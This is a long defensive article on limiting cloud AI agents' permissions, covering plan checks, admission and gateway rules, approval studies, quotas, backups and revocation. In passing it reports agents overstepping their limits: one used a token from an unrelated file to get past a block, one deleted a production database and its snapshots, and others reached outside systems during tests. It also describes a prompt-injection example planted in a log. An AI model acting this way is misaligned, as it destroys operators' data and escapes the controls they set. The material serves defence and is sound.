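On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, joined the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in announcing guidance on adopting AI agents. The guidance names privilege escalation as a risk. TechInformed reports that the agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advise starting with low-risk tasks. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* also lists privilege creep, the gradual build-up of permissions, as a risk.

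The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, says the draft drew over 600 formal responses. NIST has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback. Companies that want detailed technical rules for agents' permissions therefore still depend largely on cloud providers, which also sell the services that agents use.

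### The cost of tight and loose limits

Under the principle of least privilege, a principal should have only the permissions its work requires. An administrator can apply this to a fixed program by reading the code, but nobody knows which permissions an agent requires until its task is under way.

An agent can't do some useful work if it lacks permissions that its task turns out to need. If it has more permissions than the task needs, an attacker could use the extra ones, or the agent could use them by mistake. Granting more permissions reduces the number missing but usually increases the number the task doesn't need.

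A small gap can block many tasks. Suppose each action in a task has a 95% chance of being permitted, independently of the others. The chance that the agent can complete six actions is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

so about a quarter of such tasks would fail. At 99%, about 6% would fail. Real tasks are less random, since the same missing permission may block one kind of repair every time and never affect another.

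AWS suggests asking both whether an agent needs a permission and what would happen if the agent used it for the wrong purpose. This is a sensible way to choose limits, but it doesn't determine how much blocked work is acceptable. AWS gives no figures for blocked work or unused permissions, and Podala Narasimha's paper reports no measurements either.

AWS's advice also shows how hard it is to keep limits tight. Its March guide tells customers to start with restrictive policies and relax them as they learn what their agents need. The April guide warns that agents accumulate permissions this way, because developers add them one at a time and rarely remove any, and recommends a review every quarter.

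Records of which services a role has used can help with these reviews, but they cannot show which permissions the agent will need. An agent may need permission to restore a database only once in two years, and an administrator who removes it as unused may not learn that it was needed until an outage. Permissions that an attacker could use may also appear in the records every day, because the agent needs them for ordinary work.

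Blocked agents may look for other ways to finish a task, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token from an unrelated file. A company that restricts an agent's role should also remove other credentials from the files and settings that the agent can read.

AWS recommends giving agents more freedom for particular kinds of work as their record improves, while keeping some limits permanently where the possible harm is too great. The shop could keep permanent limits on policy edits and payments, and give the agent more freedom with functions that only count messages. It would still lose some automation. An employee would have to repair the nightly function, and if a new function needed to read both the queue and the product list, somebody would have to create a role for it before the agent could continue.

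## Checking a change before it is applied

The limits described so far allow or forbid a whole kind of action, but many actions are harmless in one case and harmful in another. For example, replacing a function's code may repair the function or let an attacker use its role. A company can let an agent make more of these changes if it checks each one before it takes effect. Infrastructure as code makes such checks possible, because an agent can describe a change in files without having permission to make it.

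### From a proposal to a change in the account

*Terraform* (2022), a paper on the infrastructure-as-code tool, describes how Terraform scans a customer's files and generates a plan of the actions needed. In a separate stage, called apply, it carries out these actions through the cloud provider's interface and updates its state file. A company can put checks between the two stages:

1. The agent proposes a change to the files, usually as a pull request. It needs permission to propose changes to the repository, but none to change the account. The files show the wanted result, not which existing resources will change or disappear.
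2. Terraform compares the files with its state file and the account, and computes the plan. The plan lists every resource that Terraform will create, change or delete, but does not show what a function's code will do.
3. A program checks the plan against policy as code. It catches only the mistakes that somebody has written a rule for.
4. A person approves the plan where the rules require it. People can notice that a change makes no sense, but they may miss one line in a long plan.
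5. A separate identity, which the agent cannot use, applies the approved plan. The provider checks this identity's permissions and may still refuse a request.

In the DataTalks.Club case, a plan computed from the old state file would have listed the database and servers for deletion.

The identity that applies the changes usually needs broad permissions because it makes everybody's changes. An agent that can edit the pipeline or the rules could use this identity indirectly, so the company has to prevent the agent from editing either. The planning step should have only read access, which is all it needs. Terraform can run programs named in the files while it computes a plan, so an unreviewed proposal could expose this step's credentials, as the build's credentials were exposed in the Amazon Q case.

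### How far model-written changes get

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) measured where model-written Terraform files fail. Each of the 186 tasks described AWS resources in ordinary words. Jouini checked first whether the files were valid, then whether Terraform could compute a plan, and finally whether the plan satisfied rules that described what the task asked for. The table shows the results when the models had one attempt and no access to documentation.

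| Model | Invalid files | No plan | Broke a rule | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 |

Most of these failures are safe, because Terraform stops before changing anything. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 made an encryption key and a log depend on each other, so Terraform could not create either one first.

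As models improve, the rules matter more because more files get far enough to be checked against them. GPT-4o passed 70.4% of tasks when it could look up documentation, and 84.4% when it also received error messages and could retry up to three times, but the number of tasks that failed the rules rose from 9 to 14. When Jouini put the text of the rules in the prompt, only 3 tasks failed them. A company can therefore avoid many rejections by showing an agent the rules. But this also reveals to attackers what the rules forbid, so the rules should not depend on secrecy.

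Files can also pass the technical checks and still be wrong. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found valid scripts that left out a necessary resource or set up the right resource incorrectly.

### What a plan leaves out

Some values do not exist until the provider has created a resource. If a change creates both a role and a function that uses it, the plan may show the role's identifier as unknown. A rule that requires a particular identifier may then reject a correct change, and Jouini had to fix benchmark rules that did this. A rule that forbids a particular identifier may accept a change that turns out to use it, which is more dangerous. When a rule needs a value that is still unknown, it is safer to send the change to a person.

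The provider may also reject a plan that has passed every check. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a valid template that names an outdated machine image, the file a server starts from. The mistake appears only when somebody tries to create the server. Terraform may have made other changes by then, leaving the account in a state nobody reviewed.

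A plan covers only the resources that its own files and state file describe. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same server. One is trying to delete it permanently, and the second is trying to delete and recreate it. If the second agent deletes the server first, the other agent's request fails, but it keeps retrying and eventually deletes the new server. Each agent's plan would have looked correct to a reviewer.

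Li and colleagues are building a system called CloudWeaver to prevent such conflicts. It keeps a shared graph of resources, their dependencies and the remaining capacity. When an agent sends a request, CloudWeaver works out how it would change the graph, and delays or refuses the request if it conflicts with another agent's work. It checks the current graph again just before sending the request to the provider. The preliminary results come from a test on Microsoft's Azure cloud. CloudWeaver is mainly meant to coordinate agents, so it would not necessarily stop a harmful request that doesn't conflict with another agent's work.

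A plan shows a new trigger but not what will happen when it fires. For example, connecting a queue to a function adds a few lines to the plan, regardless of what the function does with the permissions its role grants.

### A plan rule for the shop

Suppose the shop takes permissions (b), (c) and (d) away from its agent and lets it propose changes to Terraform files instead. The false diagnosis leads the agent to propose a new function that has the role app-migrate and is connected to the orders queue. The Terraform plan lists both the function and its connection to the queue.

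The shop wants a rule against functions that take input from outsiders and can edit access policies. Let S be the account's current resources, Δ the planned change, and S + Δ the account after the change. As before, ρ(f) is the role of function f, and A(r) is the set of actions that role r allows. The shop rejects the plan if S + Δ contains a function f such that

- an outsider can write to a source that triggers f, and
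- A(ρ(f)) includes editing access policies.

The agent's proposal breaks this rule. The rule has to cover the whole account as it would be after the change, not only the plan, because the agent could propose the function in one plan and the connection in a later one.

| Proposal | Rule that reads only the plan | Rule that reads the whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Function with app-migrate and its connection, together | Rejects it | Rejects it |
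| Function with app-migrate alone | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Connection to that function, a day later | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Function with app-queue and its connection | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The shop could also reject any new function that can edit access policies, whether or not it has a trigger. This rule is simpler, and it is safer because a trigger can be added later without going through Terraform.

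No rule about roles can catch the problem in the last row of the table. A function with the app-queue role may clear the queue properly or send customers' orders to an outside address, and the plan looks the same either way. Changes to the nightly function raise the same problem, since the plan shows only that its code will change. A rule can send the change to a person, who then has to read the code.

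### Rules that look at the content of a change

Permissions can also be too coarse when a change involves only one resource. Kubernetes runs most programs as several identical copies, and operators scale a program by changing the number of copies. Podala Narasimha points out that a Kubernetes role can allow an agent to scale a program but cannot set a minimum number of copies. An agent with this permission can therefore switch off a shop's checkout by scaling it to zero.

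To prevent this, the paper adds an admission rule, which Kubernetes applies to a request after checking the sender's permissions and before making the change. The rule works as follows:

1. It covers requests to create, change or delete two kinds of object, Deployments and StatefulSets, which keep programs running.
2. It applies only if the sender's identity belongs to the namespace for agents. A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes cluster.
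3. It refuses changes to objects in the control plane's namespaces or in the agents' own namespace.
4. It refuses all deletions.
5. It refuses to set the number of copies to zero.

Kubernetes records each refusal. It also refuses a request if an error prevents it from evaluating the rule.

An agent can still do harm within this rule by scaling a busy program from fifty copies to one, or by replacing it with a broken version. A company could set a higher minimum number of copies for each important program, but somebody would have to choose these minimums and keep them up to date.

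The second step also needs care. In the architecture that Podala Narasimha recommends, agents cannot reach the Kubernetes interface directly. They call tool servers, which send requests under their own identities from a different namespace, so the rule as printed would not apply to these requests. The architecture therefore extends such rules to the tool servers' identities, but a company that copied only the printed example could miss this.

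Podala Narasimha reports no measured results for this rule but proposes a useful test, switching off the other protections one at a time to see whether the remaining one still prevents the harm.

### Rules at the tool gateway and at the cloud's interface

A company can also check a request at the gateway between the agent and its tools. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway sends the name of the agent, the user, the tool and the tool's arguments to a program that evaluates the rules. The example policy lets agents read within their own namespaces and open pull requests in approved repositories. It requires approval for disruptive actions in production, such as restarting a program. It blocks requests to scale anything to zero, along with any request that no rule allows.

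| | Rule at the tool gateway | Rule at the cloud's own interface |
|---|---|---|
| What it can use | The user, the tool, its arguments and details of the session | The sender's identity and the requested change |
| Can it hold a request for approval? | Yes | No, it accepts or refuses at once |
| Does it apply if somebody uses stolen credentials directly? | No | Yes, if it covers the identity they belong to |

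The paper uses both kinds of rule and bans scaling to zero in each. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a log, telling agents to free capacity by scaling the checkout to zero. If an agent follows it, the gateway rejects the call. If the gateway is misconfigured and lets the call through, Kubernetes rejects the request.

Rules on a Terraform plan have the same weakness as rules at the gateway, because they check only changes that go through the pipeline. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a plan rule would not have stopped it. The shop should therefore keep its account-wide denial of policy edits.

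Writing the same rule in two places can also lead to contradictions. Podala Narasimha's guidelines let agents restart programs automatically in development, but the example gateway policy has no rule allowing this, so the gateway would refuse the restart. This mistake is harmless and easy to notice, but a rule that allows too much may go unnoticed until somebody misuses it.

### IaC-Guard-V and repairs written by models

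Companies also use models to repair security mistakes that scanners find in infrastructure files. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, tested how often such repairs work. The benchmark has 70 files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, from the test suite of a scanner called Checkov. Each file breaks a different Checkov rule. Chauhan asked three models to repair every file in three ways, for a total of 630 runs:

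- With plain instructions, the model had to fix the security mistake, but the prompt did not say what it was.
- With detailed instructions, the prompt named the rule, the resource and the lines, and the model had to answer in a fixed format.
- With feedback, the model started from the detailed instructions. If the repair failed, it saw the scanner's results and could try again, up to twice.

A repair passed if Checkov could read the file, no longer reported the original mistake, and reported no new kind of mistake. Chauhan also measured how many lines each repair changed but did not fail any repair for being too large.

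In one file, the disks of new servers were not encrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the servers' public addresses, which looked like a security improvement but left the disks unencrypted. After feedback, it added encryption.

The table gives the results for Terraform as percentages of the 50 files.

| Model | Instructions | Fixed the mistake | Introduced a new one | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
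| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| | Detailed | 34 | 4 | 34 |
| | With feedback | 92 | 2 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| | Detailed | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| | With feedback | 76 | 8 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Plain | 52 | 12 | 50 |
| | Detailed | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| | With feedback | 74 | 6 | 70 |

Checkov could parse every Terraform repair, so a check for valid files would have caught none of the failures. Most failed repairs left the original mistake in place. This may be worse than no repair if the company believes the problem is solved.

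Feedback made more difference than the choice of model. Llama with feedback passed more often than Opus without it, and cost about a twelfth as much per successful repair across all 70 files. Opus fixed 17 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 on its second and only 1 on its third, so more attempts would probably add little. But with feedback, Sonnet failed to repair three files that it repaired with plain instructions.

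Surprisingly, models did worse when the prompt named the mistake. Chauhan suggests that they concentrated on the named resource and missed the same mistake elsewhere in the file. The check covers the whole file, so a model could repair the named resource correctly and still fail. Models given plain instructions may have scored low because they weren't told which mistake to fix and fixed a different one.

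How much feedback helped also depended on the type of mistake. Averaged over the three models, it raised the success rate from 17% to 94% for resources exposed to the public, but only from 33% to 47% for insecure default settings. There was only one clear case of a mistake that depended on how several resources were connected, and none of the models could fix it. Dangerous combinations in a cloud account often depend on such connections.

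The Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both Claude models repaired all 20 under every set of instructions. With plain instructions, Llama repaired 45% of them and introduced new mistakes in another 45%, but with feedback it also repaired all 20.

The 92% for Opus probably overstates how safe its repairs are. The same scanner produced the feedback and scored the result, so the models could correct exactly what the test measured. The files also came from a public test suite, which is simpler than most real infrastructure and may have been in the models' training data. Chauhan did not deploy the repaired files or check that they still worked as intended. A model that deleted the faulty resource could apparently pass all three checks. A Terraform plan would show the deletion, so a company should check the plan as well as the scanner results.

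### Rehearsing a change in a replica

A company can test a change in a replica, a separate copy of the environment, before making it in production. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Yang and colleagues in which an agent corrects insecure cloud settings. The agent tries corrections in an isolated replica, then applies only the successful steps in production.

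The shop could rehearse the change to find effects that the plan leaves out. It would create the function in a replica account, connect it to a copy of the orders queue and place a test order. If the function then edited an access policy, the shop would see the edit by comparing the replica's policies before and after the test. It would not need a rule about app-migrate, or even to know that the role could edit policies.

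A rehearsal covers only what happens during the test. The function might edit policies only when an order contains a certain word, or only in the real account, much as the script in the Amazon Q case reportedly ran only in production builds. A replica may also unintentionally differ from production, such as by having less data or different roles.

The replica must not contain working credentials for production, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found. Copying customers' data into the replica would create another place to steal it from, so the shop should use invented orders.

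For physical systems, a computer model can take the place of a replica. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes digital twins, models of data centres that operators keep synchronised with the real equipment. Before an agent moves work between machines, the twin can simulate the move to show whether it would overload a cooling circuit. A twin can predict only the effects that its designers have included, and a simulated cloud account would have the same limitation.

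### How well people review changes

Human approval is the usual way to catch what automatic checks miss, and AWS made peer review mandatory for production access after its Cost Explorer outage. Podala Narasimha notes that a policy can block arguments known to be harmful but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. For example, an engineer may know that a database is slow because of a sale and that restarting it would make things worse. Shahriar and colleagues say that most agents for defensive security work also keep a person involved, and they see this as a deliberate way to manage risk.

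A company cannot have people review everything. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) recommends letting agents do routine tasks alone and involving people when the stakes are high. Podala Narasimha divides the work like this:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
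| Make a change directly | Automatic | A person is notified | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

The best direct evidence on the quality of approvals comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which studies requests that look harmless alone but complete a forbidden sequence. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor the totals of some invoices but not the individual entries. The agent copies the entries into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

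The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and divided them among four kinds of approval screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
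| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving reviewers more information apparently helped a great deal, but the benefit of organising it better is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen, so the last screen did not help in those cases.

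The study used office tasks such as email and procurement, and the volunteers were not necessarily cloud engineers, who might do better. But half of the requests were harmful, and engineers who see a harmful request once a month would probably be less alert. Checking 100 requests a day at about 33 seconds each would take someone 55 minutes.

The findings fit the shop's case well. A request to connect a function to the orders queue looks routine on its own. To recognise the danger, an employee has to know which role the function has, what that role allows and who can write to the queue. An approval screen should therefore show the part of the resource graph around the change. A monitor could also add a note that the agent had read visitors' text before proposing the change.

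Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that collects this kind of evidence for office tasks. It records all the sources that went into each file, including those of any older files the agent used to make it. It labels a request as allowed, forbidden or unknown, and can block the last two. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked requests automatically, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. This suggests that companies should enforce a limit automatically wherever they can state it precisely, and have people review the changes that require judgement.

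A review step also offers no protection if people skip it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code scanner and so benefits from this finding.

An approval should apply only to the change that the person saw. Podala Narasimha's gateway ties each approval to the exact tool and arguments and makes it expire, so an agent cannot use it for something else. But the same command can have different effects if the account changes after the approval. For example, an approval tied to Grigorev's "destroy" command would still have been valid after the agent replaced the state file. With Terraform, the company can avoid this by having the person approve a saved plan, applying exactly that plan, and computing a new one if the state has changed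 since.

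## Limiting and repairing the damage

Some harmful changes will pass every check, and reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study missed some even with the best approval screen. A company therefore also has to limit how far the damage can spread and be able to repair it.

Companies can use five kinds of limit, each on a different effect. Each kind has a weak point, usually something that several agents or programs share.

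| Limit | What it bounds | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account | The resources that the agent's permissions apply to | A deployment pipeline or credential store that several accounts share |
| Outbound network rules | Where programs can send data | The model provider, which the rules have to allow |
| Isolated execution | What generated code can do to the machine it runs on | The metadata service, which supplies credentials |
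| Quotas and spending limits | The number of resources and their cost | A quota or key that several programs share |
| Rate limits on changes | The number of changes before somebody reacts | A tool gateway that counts only the requests passing through it |

### Separate accounts

AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* strongly recommends separate accounts, and lists putting unrelated workloads with different data sensitivity in one account as a common mistake. An agent with its own account could delete everything there without touching the company's databases in other accounts. A company could also open an account for each task and close it afterwards. This would remove most of what the task left behind, but somebody would have to set up and manage all these accounts.

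AWS describes sandbox accounts as the places with the most freedom to experiment, and they are typically cut off from a company's internal services and data. An operations agent can't work in such isolation because it has to diagnose systems in other accounts. Each connection it is given to another account weakens that isolation. For example, if one pipeline deploys to two accounts, an agent that can change the pipeline can reach both.

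Agents may also share text and credentials outside the accounts. *Airlock* (2026), which proposes a way to contain faults in groups of agents, points out that shared message boards and credential caches have no boundaries between tasks. An agent that copies planted text to a shared board can mislead agents in other accounts, which then act with their own permissions. Operators who can't trace the text must either stop one agent, which may not be enough, or stop them all.

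### Outbound network limits

In Podala Narasimha's design, agents can connect only to the tool gateway, the model provider and DNS. This leaves few ways to send out stolen data and prevents planted code from downloading more software. The network rules have to identify outside services by name because their IP addresses change. The built-in network rules in AWS's managed Kubernetes service can't do this, so customers have to add another program or a proxy. Azure and Google offer name-based rules themselves.

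Data can still leave through the model provider, because the agent sends its context there, including any private data it has read. A rule that allows the provider's address also allows traffic to an attacker's account with the same provider. The paper's example rules also let an agent look up any internet name, and those lookups can carry small amounts of data out. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems during tests, so companies should test these limits from inside the agent's environment.

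Some data can leave without crossing the customer's network. An agent with the right permission can share a disk snapshot with another account through a control-plane request, and AWS warns that this works even for snapshots in a locked backup vault. The agent's network rules also don't cover functions it creates, and those functions can reach the internet by default.

### Isolated execution of generated code

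Agents often write scripts and run them immediately. Containers, the usual way of separating programs on a server, share the core of the operating system, so a flaw there can let a script escape. Podala Narasimha recommends gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and handles them itself, or Kata Containers, which runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine. The scripts get no credentials and no outside network access, and each session gets a fresh environment so that nothing carries over from one user to the next.

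Cutting an interpreter off from the internet does not always keep credentials from the code it runs. In AgentCore, such code could still get a role's credentials from the metadata service.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) says that Codex CLI, a coding agent, can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox guarantees bounded damage. That is plausible for damage to the user's machine. But an agent with cloud credentials can deploy code through the control plane, and that code, like the shop's new function, runs outside the sandbox.

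### Quotas and spending limits

AWS sets quotas on how many resources of various kinds an account can have, and suggests using them against excessive creation and malicious spending. A quota refuses a request immediately, whereas a spending alarm has to wait for billing data. If q is the quota, c the hourly cost of each resource and t the hours until somebody stops them, the greatest possible cost is

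q × c × t

If each server costs $33 an hour, as in the Sysdig case, a quota of ten servers would limit the cost over eight hours to 10 × $33 × 8 = $2,640. A quota of two would limit it to $528.

AWS also limits how many requests an account can send in a given time. If an agent in a runaway loop uses up this allowance, employees using the same account may be unable to send the requests that would stop it. Running the agent in a separate account avoids this problem.

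Account quotas don't cover keys for outside services. Only the model provider could have capped the use of the key stolen from METR.

### Rate limits on changes

Podala Narasimha limits how many changes each agent can make in a given period. A circuit breaker hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the original problem. An agent limited to five changes an hour could still make fifty during a ten-hour night, and one may be enough to cause serious damage, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took a single request.

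A budget can instead count potential harm. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource r a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and subtracts from an agent's budget before each action. If β is agent p's budget and u the part already used, the agent can still affect

{ r in p's scope : blast(r) ≤ β − u }

Suppose the budget is 1, the orders queue has a score of 0.4 and the payments have a score of 0.8. After using the queue, the agent has 0.6 left and can no longer access the payments. An agent that delegates work can't give a sub-agent a wider scope or a larger remaining budget than its own. The paper proves that this bounds the damage from a compromised sub-agent, but the bound is only as reliable as the scores. Somebody sets them at deployment, so they may not cover resources that the agent creates later. They could also miss combinations, such as a function and a queue connection that each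 look harmless but together allow policy edits.

### Changes that can be undone

An agent can safely have more freedom with changes that are easy to reverse. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns this into a score for each proposed repair a:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a))

B(a) is the estimated blast radius of repair a, B_max is the largest among the repairs considered during the incident, and r(a) is how easily people can undo this type of action. The values of r come from 30 hand-labelled recovery records. For example, r is 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart. By default, repairs that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person.

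An attacker might exploit a flaw in the score, which depends on the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration. A restart with the largest blast radius scores 0.10 and needs approval. If the agent also suggests an action with a blast radius 2.5 times as large, the restart's score rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the restart runs automatically although it is no safer than before.

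The system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) saves a network device's configuration before changing it and automatically restores the saved version if later checks fail or the network's health worsens. This repairs a bad setting, but it can't recover data that left the network in the meantime.

Deletion protection is a setting that somebody has to switch off before deleting a resource. It prevents many accidents, but an agent with permission to change the setting can switch it off first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Grigorev added deletion protection and regular restore tests after losing his database.

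Delayed deletion, such as the 48-hour delay described in Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), leaves time to notice a mistake. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also delays deleting backups. Two days may still be too short for a small company. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the data is gone by Sunday evening, before anyone returns to work.

Encryption keys need the same protection, because deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* waits 7 to 30 days (30 by default) before deleting a key, and the customer can cancel during that time. The key stops working as soon as the wait begins, so programs that need it fail at once, which is disruptive but makes the mistake easy to notice.

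### Backups the agent cannot delete

A snapshot protects against a failed disk even if the agent can delete it. It offers much less protection against the agent, because whatever leads the agent to delete the database may lead it to delete the snapshot too. The chance of losing both is

P(database lost) × P(backup lost, given that the database is lost)

Suppose two copies of the data each have a 1% chance of being lost in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If every loss instead comes from someone misusing one credential to delete both copies, the chance is 1 in 100.

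Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested this with agents' own files on Linux. They kept one set of backups under the same user as the agent and another in protected storage. Either set could repair ordinary corruption. When the attacks also destroyed the backups the agent could reach, only the protected set survived, and it restored the files after all eight attacks. The test didn't involve cloud snapshots, but the same reasoning applies to them.

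Protecting a backup with a separate credential is not enough if the agent can obtain that credential. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists indirect routes to a backup, such as taking on an administrator's role, editing an access policy, finding a stored token, or asking a service with broader rights to delete it. Jarmak recommends testing a boundary by attempting the forbidden action with the agent's ordinary identity and checking that the system refuses. A second test should confirm that any identity with extra rights can do its one intended task and nothing else destructive.

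AWS offers a lock for backup vaults. In governance mode, anyone with the right permissions can remove it. In compliance mode, after a grace period of at least three days, nobody can delete a backup before its retention period ends, including the account's root user and AWS itself. Some gaps remain:

- If the customer closes the account and doesn't reopen it within 90 days, AWS deletes the backups despite the lock.
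- Somebody can temporarily block the restoration of a server by disabling its machine image.
- If the agent can schedule the deletion of the key that encrypts a backup, the lock may end up preserving data that nobody can read.
- A backup set to last forever stays in the vault, and on the bill, forever. An agent that can create backups should therefore work under a maximum retention period.

A company also has to choose which backup to restore. A recent one may already contain the attacker's changes, while restoring an older one loses more legitimate work. Chen and colleagues regard this choice as an unsolved problem. At a minimum, the company should keep backups for longer than it usually takes to notice a problem.

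### When creation outpaces removal

Most leftovers come from tasks that went well. Suppose a company's agents create 20 resources a week and its staff remove 17. If the company starts with N₀ resources, creates c a week and removes d, the number after t weeks is

N(t) = N₀ + (c − d) × t

Staff remove 17 of the 20 resources (85%) that the company's agents create each week, which leaves 3 × 52 = 156 after a year. If the agents then double their output to 40 a week and staff still remove only 17, the next year adds 23 × 52 = 1,196 more.

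How much the attack surface grows depends on what the leftover resources can do. A forgotten function that only writes logs adds little, but the shop's unused role app-migrate gave its agent a way to edit policies. Shared permissions can make the attack surface grow much faster. If the 156 leftovers were agents with AgentCore's original default role, each could reach the memory of the other 155, for a total of 156 × 155 = 24,180 access paths.

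If every resource expires automatically after four weeks, the company never has more than 20 × 4 = 80 of these at once, however long its agents keep working.

### Expiry dates and ownership labels

A company can set a rule that rejects any request to create a resource unless it includes labels for the agent making the request, the task, the responsible employee and an expiry date. The agent shouldn't be able to change these labels afterwards, because text planted by an attacker could lead it to extend the resource's life or attribute the resource to another team.

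Roles should expire too. In AWS, an administrator can write an end date into a role's policy, so the permissions end even if nobody deletes the role. If app-migrate's permissions had expired when the migration ended, the role would have been useless before the operations agent could pass it.

The program that deletes expired resources needs broad deletion rights, so agents must not be able to change its code or settings. The program is safer if it disables a resource first and deletes it some days later, because another program may have come to depend on that resource. It should never delete the only copy of data just because a label has expired.

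Labels don't show everything an agent left behind. If the agent changed the code of an existing function, the function's labels still show its original owner and date. A check after each task should therefore compare the account with its state before the task, including code versions, access policies, triggers and schedules. It also has to cover outside services, where the agent may have created a token or a website address.

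### What the logs must record

The single trace that Podala Narasimha recommends has to join a person's request to its last effect in the account. In the shop's case, it would need these records:

| Record | What it has to contain |
|---|---|
| The employee's question | The employee's identity and a task number |
| The agent's reading | The task number and the log entries that entered its context |
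| The tool call | The task number, the arguments and any approval |
| The request to create the function | The task number, the function's identifier and the role passed to it |
| The function's run | The function's identifier, its code version and the message that started it |
| The policy edit | The role session and the run that used it |

The shop should store these records where the agent can't change them, because an agent that can delete them can hide a mistake or an attack.

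Good records can show who took an action but not whether it was wrong. Chen and colleagues could identify the changed file and the responsible agent in all 21 attacks they traced, but they could do the same in 21 matching harmless runs. In 8 of the attacks, the planted text came from a user or the network, so a record of file reads could not show its source. The agent's own record therefore has to include everything that entered its context.

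### What revoking a credential leaves behind

Podala Narasimha recommends stopping an agent with a single rehearsed action that revokes its identity, shuts it down, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. This prevents new requests from the agent, but its functions can still run under their own roles, and any user it created still has working keys. In the Sysdig case, disabling only the stolen keys would have left the intruder's new administrator account in place.

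*Airlock* notes that containment helps only if it takes effect before the harmful action does. An approval can also outlast the authority behind it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested 112 scripted operations whose authority had changed, for example because it had expired or been revoked. Fixed checks stopped none of them, while rechecking authority before each sensitive operation stopped all 112. Legitimate work still succeeded in all 32 comparison cases. The tests ran locally, so they don't show how quickly a revocation would spread through a large cloud system.

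*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends planning recovery before an incident, and suggests that revoking something should also invalidate what came from it. For a cloud account, this could work as follows:

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials.
2. Disable the triggers and schedules it created or could have changed, because they can start code at any moment.
3. List everything the agent created or changed, then everything those resources and identities created or changed, and repeat until the list stops growing.
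4. Save the code and logs as evidence. Then disable the identities on the list and remove the resources that nobody needs.
5. Restore altered code, settings and data from copies made before the incident.

The third step resembles TAC's search for permissions, except that it follows what actually happened. One missing log entry can hide everything after it in the chain. None of these steps can recover stolen data that has left the account.

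### The shop's agent in its own account

The shop now moves its agent to an account of its own and keeps backups and audit records in another account that the agent can't reach. The organisation-wide denial of policy edits stays in place. The agent's permissions change as follows:

- (a) It reads copies of the website's logs.
- (b) It can create functions only in its own account, and the only role it can pass is a new app-queue there. The roles app-billing and app-migrate belong to the shop's original account, so the agent's functions can't use them.
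- (c) It can connect its functions to the orders queue, because the queue's policy now admits app-queue from the other account.
- (d) It can change code only in its own account. For the shop's existing functions, it has to propose a change, which an employee reviews.

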